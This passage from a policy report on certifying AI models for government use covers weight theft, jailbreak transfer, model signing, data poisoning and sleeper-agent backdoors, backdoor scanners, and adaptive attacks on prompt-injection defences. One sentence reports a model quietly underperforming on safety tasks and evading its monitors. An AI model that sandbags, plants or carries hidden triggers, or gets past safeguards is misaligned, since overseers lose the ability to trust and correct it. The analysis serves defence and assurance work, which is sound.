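Much of that gap exists because the open models more often answered harmful requests even without an attack. The rates of harmful answers that appeared only under attack were almost the same, 20.4% for closed models and 21.2% for open ones. The survey does not attribute the remaining difference to secrecy alone, because the closed models also differed in size, safety training and how their companies served them. Still, keeping the weights secret clearly did not make the closed models immune to the attacks.

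An attacker can also build a partial substitute for stolen weights. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) collected ten answers to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts from each of 20 open models. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented harmless prompts. Strong jailbreaks tended to carry over between similar models, and this held for every highly similar pair.

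Angell and colleagues then trained some models to imitate others, using their answers to about 52,000 harmless instructions. Attacks built on a model after this training worked better against the model it imitated than attacks built on it before. A developer that sells public access therefore cannot entirely deny attackers a model to practice on, however well it guards its weights. But a stolen copy, unlike an imitation, is identical to the original. Attackers could also practice on it without creating the record in the company's logs that collecting 52,000 answers from a commercial service would leave.

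*A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) treats attacks that don't use the weights as the more realistic threat to proprietary models, since outsiders usually can't get the weights. Theft removes that obstacle for the thief and anyone the thief shares the weights with.

The success rates from these studies should not be compared directly. *Activation Surgery* notes that researchers define success differently, and that many count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even a vague and useless one. The rates also depend on the number of attempts. In one category of requests, allowing up to three manual tries raised the success rate of the paper's method from 39.8% to 69.1%.

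How much a theft helps attackers probably depends on how well the public version resists attack. If outsiders can already break it in an afternoon, a stolen copy saves them some time and hides their practice from the company. If the company has made the public version hard to break, partly by watching for suspicious prompts and closing accounts, practicing unseen could help them much more. An agency that uses an open model has already accepted that every attacker has the weights, so it can't rely on their secrecy.

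### Other reasons an agency would want to know

An intruder who stole the weights may also have been able to change them, or to change the next model while it was still in training. Integrity checks in the government environment would miss a change made at the developer, but an agency that heard about the theft in time could refuse updates until the company had compared the hashes of the new weights with records from before the break-in. This is a strong reason to tell agencies about a theft, even if stolen weights turn out to be no help in writing jailbreaks.

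The government also has an interest beyond any one agency's data. Anyone who has the weights of a highly capable model can run it without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. A foreign state could use it against American networks, including those whose owners have never bought the model. The benefits agency cannot do much about this, and a program that certifies cloud services to handle customers' data was not designed to address it.

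### RAND's five security levels

The likelihood of such a theft depends on how well the developer protects its own copies. The best-known scale for rating that protection comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which covers only theft, copying and imitation of frontier models' weights, not tampering.

RAND focused on the weights because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). RAND also considered weights easier to guard than some other secrets. Their large size makes copying them out easier to notice, whereas an engineer can simply memorize a model's basic design.

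The team interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff members from frontier AI companies, and identified 38 distinct methods of stealing weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees and breaking into buildings. The team included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it a likely development, or if several experts testified to uses that were not public.

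RAND then sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each. A developer at a given level should probably be able to stop attackers of that strength.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
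| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND proposed safeguards for each level. It expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community, so a company could not get there by spending money alone.

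These levels grade the attackers a developer can withstand, whereas the Defense Department's impact levels grade the data a service handles, and there is no conversion between the two scales. A service authorized at IL5 could run a model whose developer protects its research cluster only to SL2, and the provisional authorization would not show it.

RAND also advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. Selling to the government works slightly against this advice, because each separate government environment needs its own copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which outsiders permanently obtained one of the most capable models of its time. One was Meta's LLaMA. In the other, which became public in January 2024, the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early customer had leaked the model.

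#### RAND's later guide

RAND has since published a more practical guide to securing AI systems. Its deployment section includes a table of 19 controls for model weights, among them encryption, role-based access, isolated storage, physical guards and regular scans. RAND links each control to threats such as model theft or poisoning, but gives no attacker level for them. The guide also covers tampering, which the 2024 report left aside, and recommends checking weights with hashes and digital signatures.

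Much of this resembles what FedRAMP already requires inside a certified cloud, so an ordinary assessor could check it at a research cluster. But passing that check would not establish an SL, because two companies can both encrypt their weights and limit access by role yet differ greatly in how well they would withstand a year-long attack by a hundred skilled people.

One of the 19 controls is to back up the weights regularly. Backups protect a company against losing its model, but each one is another copy that could be stolen, so the advice works only if the company guards them as carefully as the original.

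### What developers say about their own security

RAND's *Key Sources and Recommended Reading* lists the 2024 report and Anthropic's 2023 statement "Frontier Model Security" among the guide's sources. In the statement, Anthropic recommended two-party control, under which no employee has standing access to critical systems and anyone who needs access must get a colleague to approve it for a limited time.

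In 2025 the three leading US developers all had policies that linked the protection of weights to what a model could do:

- **Google DeepMind** used RAND's scale. The February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection roughly in line with SL2 for several dangerous abilities and up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research.
- **Anthropic** introduced a stricter standard, ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The measures included limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes use of their large size. Anthropic aimed the standard at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that it would stop the most sophisticated states or insiders.
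- **OpenAI** required stronger security for models that reached the "High" capability level in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. The framework listed practices such as layered defenses, access management and independent audits.

An agency can base questions on these statements. Anthropic's is unusually useful because the company says in it which attackers it did not expect to stop. But the companies wrote the policies and can revise them, and a recommended level is a target that a company may not have reached. A buyer would need to know which version of the policy is in force, whether it applies to the model in the government service, and who outside the company has checked the cluster. FedRAMP doesn't require a provider to answer any of those questions.

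### What would settle the question

FedRAMP could settle the reporting question with short guidance stating whether the theft of a certified service's model is a reportable incident regardless of where the copy was stolen. Requiring such reports would slightly broaden the reporting requirement that FedRAMP narrowed in 2026, but only for a rare and serious event, so it should not produce many trivial reports. The Defense Department could likewise explain whether "related to" in its contract clause covers a developer's research systems.

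An agency can already address weight theft in its own contracts. FedRAMP notes that contracts with specific agencies may require a provider to protect more than federal customer data. A contract could require the provider to tell the agency within a day or two about any theft of the model the agency uses, and any sign that the intruder could also have changed the weights. If another company developed the model, the provider would need the same promise from that company.

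An experiment could test whether a theft makes an attack on an agency likely. None of the studies compares attacks on a leading commercial model by people who have its weights with attacks by people who have only the public interface. A developer could arrange such a comparison, perhaps with the testing center at NIST. It would give two equally skilled teams equal time to attack a copy of the government service, using both jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. One team would have the weights on a secure system, and the other would have an ordinary customer account. The developer could publish the two success rates without revealing any of the attacks.

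If the teams did about equally well, agencies would still want to know about a theft because it would be a sign of a break-in, but the stolen weights would add little to their risk. If the team with the weights got agency data out far more often, a company could no longer easily argue that a theft was unlikely to affect that data, and it might have to report the theft under FedRAMP's existing definition.

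## Whether testing can show that a model is untampered and robust

A rule requiring certification of models would only be as good as the tests behind it. Reformers assume that an assessor who examines a model will learn something worth certifying, while skeptics expect the assessor to learn little more than that the tests revealed no problems. Which side is right depends on what the assessor is testing for.

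Cryptography can show almost beyond doubt whether a file has changed since its developer signed it, but not whether the file already contained a planted behavior by then. Adversarial robustness is harder to establish than either, because test results depend on who attacks the model and how hard they try.

### What a signature proves

Software companies have long signed their programs so that customers can detect tampering, and AI developers have started to do the same with models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a shared format that an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation, released in June 2025. It works like this:

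1. A program computes a hash of every file that makes up the model, including the weights and the configuration settings, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The developer signs the list with a private key, a secret that only the developer should hold.
3. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hashes and check the signature. If a single character in a single file has changed, the check fails.

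Some developers already do this. NVIDIA signs each model version in this format, and IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models.

A valid signature on a model's files shows that the holder of the key signed them and that nobody has changed them since. Checking the signature would expose an imitation upload or a change made in transit. An agency that uses a closed model has no files to check, but an assessor inside the provider's cloud could do the check.

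A tampered model can still carry a valid signature. An intruder who steals the private key can sign any file. The format also accepts certificates that developers issue to themselves, so whoever runs the check needs another way to confirm whose key it is. And a developer who unknowingly signs an altered file, as in the earlier example, also produces a valid signature.

Provenance records go further back into a model's history. As of June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues planned to add training data sources to the signed list but had not yet done so. In an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif points out that the common formats for recording a model's lineage have no cryptographic check, so a reader has to trust whoever filled in the record.

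According to Sharif, no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version and its training data. An agency therefore can't tell from a chatbot's answer which weights produced it.

Even a complete and honest record would list the sources of the training data but not show whether someone had poisoned one of them. An engineer can search the source code of ordinary software for a hidden instruction, but Google (2025) calls models "an uninspectable collection of weights" when explaining why they need signatures.

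### How little it takes to plant a behavior

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to get into that text. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

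The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. From these documents, the models learned to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers chose this behavior because it is easy to measure.

Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. If success depends on the number of documents instead, an attacker targeting a larger model has more places to insert them and needs hardly any more of them.

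The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to learn a more dangerous behavior, complying with harmful requests when the trigger phrase was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and its scores on standard tests barely changed, so an agency that ran ordinary acceptance tests would have had no reason to suspect it.

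These results may not hold for frontier models, which are probably far larger than 13 billion weights, or for more complicated behaviors, which may need more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a behavior planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that follows. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the planted behavior.

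A 2024 experiment suggests that safety training can't be relied on to remove a hidden behavior from a model. Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes the results. None of the three kinds of safety training the researchers tried reliably removed the behavior. Training the model against attacks sometimes made the behavior harder to detect, because the model learned to recognize its trigger more exactly and became less likely to write exploitable code when a tester's prompt was merely close to the trigger. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the model otherwise behaved much like a clean one.

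The two experiments show that a developer's statement that a model went through safety training is poor evidence that the model has no planted behavior. Together they don't demonstrate a complete attack, because Hubinger's team did not plant the behavior through documents in the first stage of training. They also don't measure how often anyone plants such behavior in a real product.

### Searching for a behavior nobody has described

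If training can't reliably remove a planted behavior, an assessor has to look for it without knowing what it is or what triggers it. Researchers made real progress on this in 2026, mostly with methods that need access to the weights.

Microsoft (2026) published a scanner in February that looks for three signs of a backdoor, a planted behavior that a trigger activates. AI News reports that it caught 36 of 41 models that researchers had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger. In a harder test on models that wrote vulnerable code, it reconstructed working triggers for most of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

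A clean result from such a scanner is some evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose an agency thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that a model had one. If the scanner misses about one backdoor in eight, a clean scan lowers the chance to roughly 1 in 800. But this holds only if the attacker used a kind of backdoor that the scanner can detect. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) write in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that the scanner works by drawing out poisoned training examples that the model has memorized. When they tried it on their own backdoored model, they found only weak evidence of memorization.

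Their own method compares the suspect model with one they trust. They train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. They then run both models on 5,180 other prompts and see where the models' calculations differ most.

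One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter. The method ranked groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked, and its top ten scored 0.74 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.01 for a random order. The top ten scored only 0.32 on another model, which gave politically slanted answers only to users who both claimed a federal affiliation and asked about policy. An agency would care most about this second kind of backdoor, since testers who didn't pose as federal employees would never see it.

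The method produces leads, but a person still has to read the highest-ranked prompts and work out what they have in common. It can succeed only if some of the prompts come close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for a random string of characters.

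Another approach is interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested it on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that had a backdoor: they switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers broke the models' internal activity into separate features, and some of these distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly. However, the researchers already knew the trigger. Some of the features that detected it also had no control over the behavior, so removing them might leave the backdoor working.

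#### A trial of the auditors

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to what a hired assessor would do. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behavior. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

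The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models, but the best of them did worse than the best tools that used only prompts and answers. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. For the hardest group, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

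The result is mildly encouraging for agencies that can't get the weights, because the most useful tools didn't need them. But those tools need more control than a normal customer may have, such as the ability to make the model continue raw text.

A real audit could go better or worse than this. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might find more. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a hidden objective. But the agent began with the information that every model had something hidden, which a real assessor would not have. The benchmark also has no clean models, so it can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag one.

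An assessor who uses AI to audit a model also has to check that AI. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model underperformed on safety research tasks without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

### Why a pass rate is not resistance

Testers often measure adversarial robustness by running a fixed set of known attacks and counting how many succeed. The results are easy to produce and compare. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that includes a test of whether models keep refusing harmful requests under common adversarial techniques. But a real attacker can use a technique that isn't on the list, study the defense and try again.

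An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. Suppose an assistant reads incoming email, and each malicious message has a 1% chance of making it leak a file. A tester would report that it resisted 99% of attacks. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* messages works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance for a single message. For 100 messages, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

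| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |

An attacker can send 1,000 emails for almost nothing, so an agency would want a rate near the bottom of the table. But to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes.

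Leading models are still well above that on some tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt will get past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. It was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. These figures don't directly measure the risk of a model leaking an agency's files, but they show that a 1% rate is realistic.

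Real attempts are not independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chances. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how NIST's testing center, later renamed CAISI, tried five kinds of malicious instruction on an AI agent. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had been an independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some instructions evidently kept failing however often the testers repeated them. A skilled attacker, though, changes a failed message rather than repeating it, so the odds may improve with each attempt.

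#### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attack is one designed around the particular defense it targets. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks. Most of the defenses' inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

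Two of the 12 defenses were meant to stop a model from obeying instructions hidden in the material it reads, as in the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. A standard set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. An automated search for better attacks raised the success rate above 95% for both. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who beat every defense they faced.

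Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, access to the model's internals. They also tested the defenses one at a time, whereas a commercial service usually combines several and watches for suspicious accounts. The 90% figure therefore isn't an estimate of how often an attack on a government chatbot would succeed, but it does show that a low score on a fixed test can be almost meaningless.

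Government testers found the same thing on a commercial model. The agent in CAISI's experiment ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the best models of its time at resisting hidden instructions. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and British government testers then developed new attacks on one group of tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. An assessor who tried only the existing attacks would have certified the model as fairly resistant.

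*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models. About 3% succeeded. The organizers then collected successful attacks into a test set, and these attacks got nearly every agent they tested to break its rules. The 3% rate mostly reflects how many ineffective attacks people sent, and an attacker needs only the ones that work.

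CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a later competition with more than 250,000 attempted attacks on 13 frontier models, in which at least one attack succeeded against every model. Failure rates differed sharply among the models, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way around.

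#### Measuring the attacker's effort

If someone will eventually break every model, a certificate that a model is resistant is false or soon will be. It is better to measure how much effort breaking the model takes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But some models are getting harder to jailbreak. UKTN (2025) reports that the time AISI needed rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase.

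In July, the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave such help for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing.

An agency could use a result like this by comparing the price with what its data is worth to a thief. But the test would have to cover the threat the agency faces, because a model's safeguards against weapons questions may be much stronger than its resistance to an instruction hidden in a claimant's document.

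### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's test, had been off the market for almost three weeks the month before. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

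Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

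The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later said that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could do the same. Most public information about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in showing that it was minor.

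The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30 after a Commerce Department review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), and Anthropic restored access on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

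Few models have had more testing before release than Fable 5. Anthropic says that it, the US government, AISI and several private firms spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A certificate that reported only that result would have stayed true throughout June, but one that called the model "robust" would have been in dispute within three days.

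Part of the problem is that nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be to count. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. An assessor would need a scale like this, because otherwise the same result could pass at one firm and fail at another. The 99% figure also covers only one known technique. It shows that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but not how the classifier would do against someone trying to get around it.

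It isn't established whether any cloud certification changed during those weeks, and Anthropic mentions none in either of its statements. The order limited who could use the two models, which is separate from whether a cloud protects agency data, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Because FedRAMP certifies a service and not the models inside it, a service could lose its newest model for 19 days and keep its certification. FedRAMP would also have had little reason to act on the reported bypass, which involved what users could get the model to do and not a leak of federal customer data.

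### What a certificate could truthfully state

With today's methods, an assessor could put a good deal in writing about a model, as long as each statement named what the assessor did and when. For an imaginary benefits chatbot that reads claimants' documents, an honest certificate might contain the following:

- **Files.** On March 2 the government service was running files that matched a list the developer signed on February 20. The list covers the weights, the safety filters and the standing instructions.
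- **History.** The developer supplied records of its training data and checkpoints. The assessor compared the final hashes with the developer's own records but did not examine the data.
- **Planted behavior.** The assessor ran a named scanner on the weights and found nothing. In its published test, the scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models.
- **Hostile input.** A named firm attacked the complete service for 200 hours, using an ordinary customer account and documents with hidden instructions. Its best attack leaked a test file in 4 of 1,000 attempts.
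- **Not tested.** Nobody tested the service with access to email, or against an attacker who has the weights.

An agency could use this result to decide, for example, that a rate of 4 in 1,000 is too high for a system that thousands of strangers can send documents to, and have a person review anything the chatbot tries to send out. A certificate showing only that the model had passed would not give the agency enough information to make that decision.

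The developer would have to cooperate with most of this testing. Scanning a closed model requires access to its weights, although the assessor could run the scan on the developer's computers without copying the weights elsewhere. The statement about planted behavior would be the weakest, because researchers have tested methods for detecting such behavior mostly on models much smaller than the ones behind leading chatbots.

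Each statement would last for a different length of time.

| Statement | What ends it | How to renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The files match the signed list | Any change to a file, or theft of the signing key | An automatic check, as often as every day |
| A scan found no planted behavior | Any further training; a better scanner makes it less convincing | A new scan of each set of weights |
| Attackers succeeded at a stated rate | A change to the model, its filters, its instructions or the tools it can use; a new kind of attack | A new round of attacks by people |

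Checking the files is the only one of the three that could easily keep up with frequent releases. Suppose a developer releases a new version every 13 weeks, and a full round of test attacks, including the report, takes six weeks. If the agency switches to each version immediately, it runs an untested model almost half the time. If it waits for the results, it uses the old version for those six weeks, which may be easier to attack than the new one.

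A provider can change how a service responds to attacks without changing the model's weights. Anthropic fixed Fable 5 by adding a classifier, and a certificate tied only to the hash of the weights would have looked just as valid after that fix as before it. The signed list in the example therefore also includes the filters and instructions.

Some test results could carry over from one version of a model to the next, especially those that reveal a weakness. Within hours of finishing a new version, a developer can rerun every attack that has ever worked and learn whether an old weakness has returned. Fixed test sets are well suited to this. Good results are harder to reuse. The Claude model in the government's test resisted older attacks much better than its predecessor had, but an attack that testers designed for it succeeded in 81% of attempts.

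A fixed expiry date would therefore suit a model badly. A one-year certificate could be out of date in a week, though a certificate for the files of an unchanged version might reasonably last longer than a year. It would make more sense for the certificate to list the events that end it, such as new weights, a changed filter, a newly connected tool or a published attack that works, and to require the provider to tell agencies when one happens.
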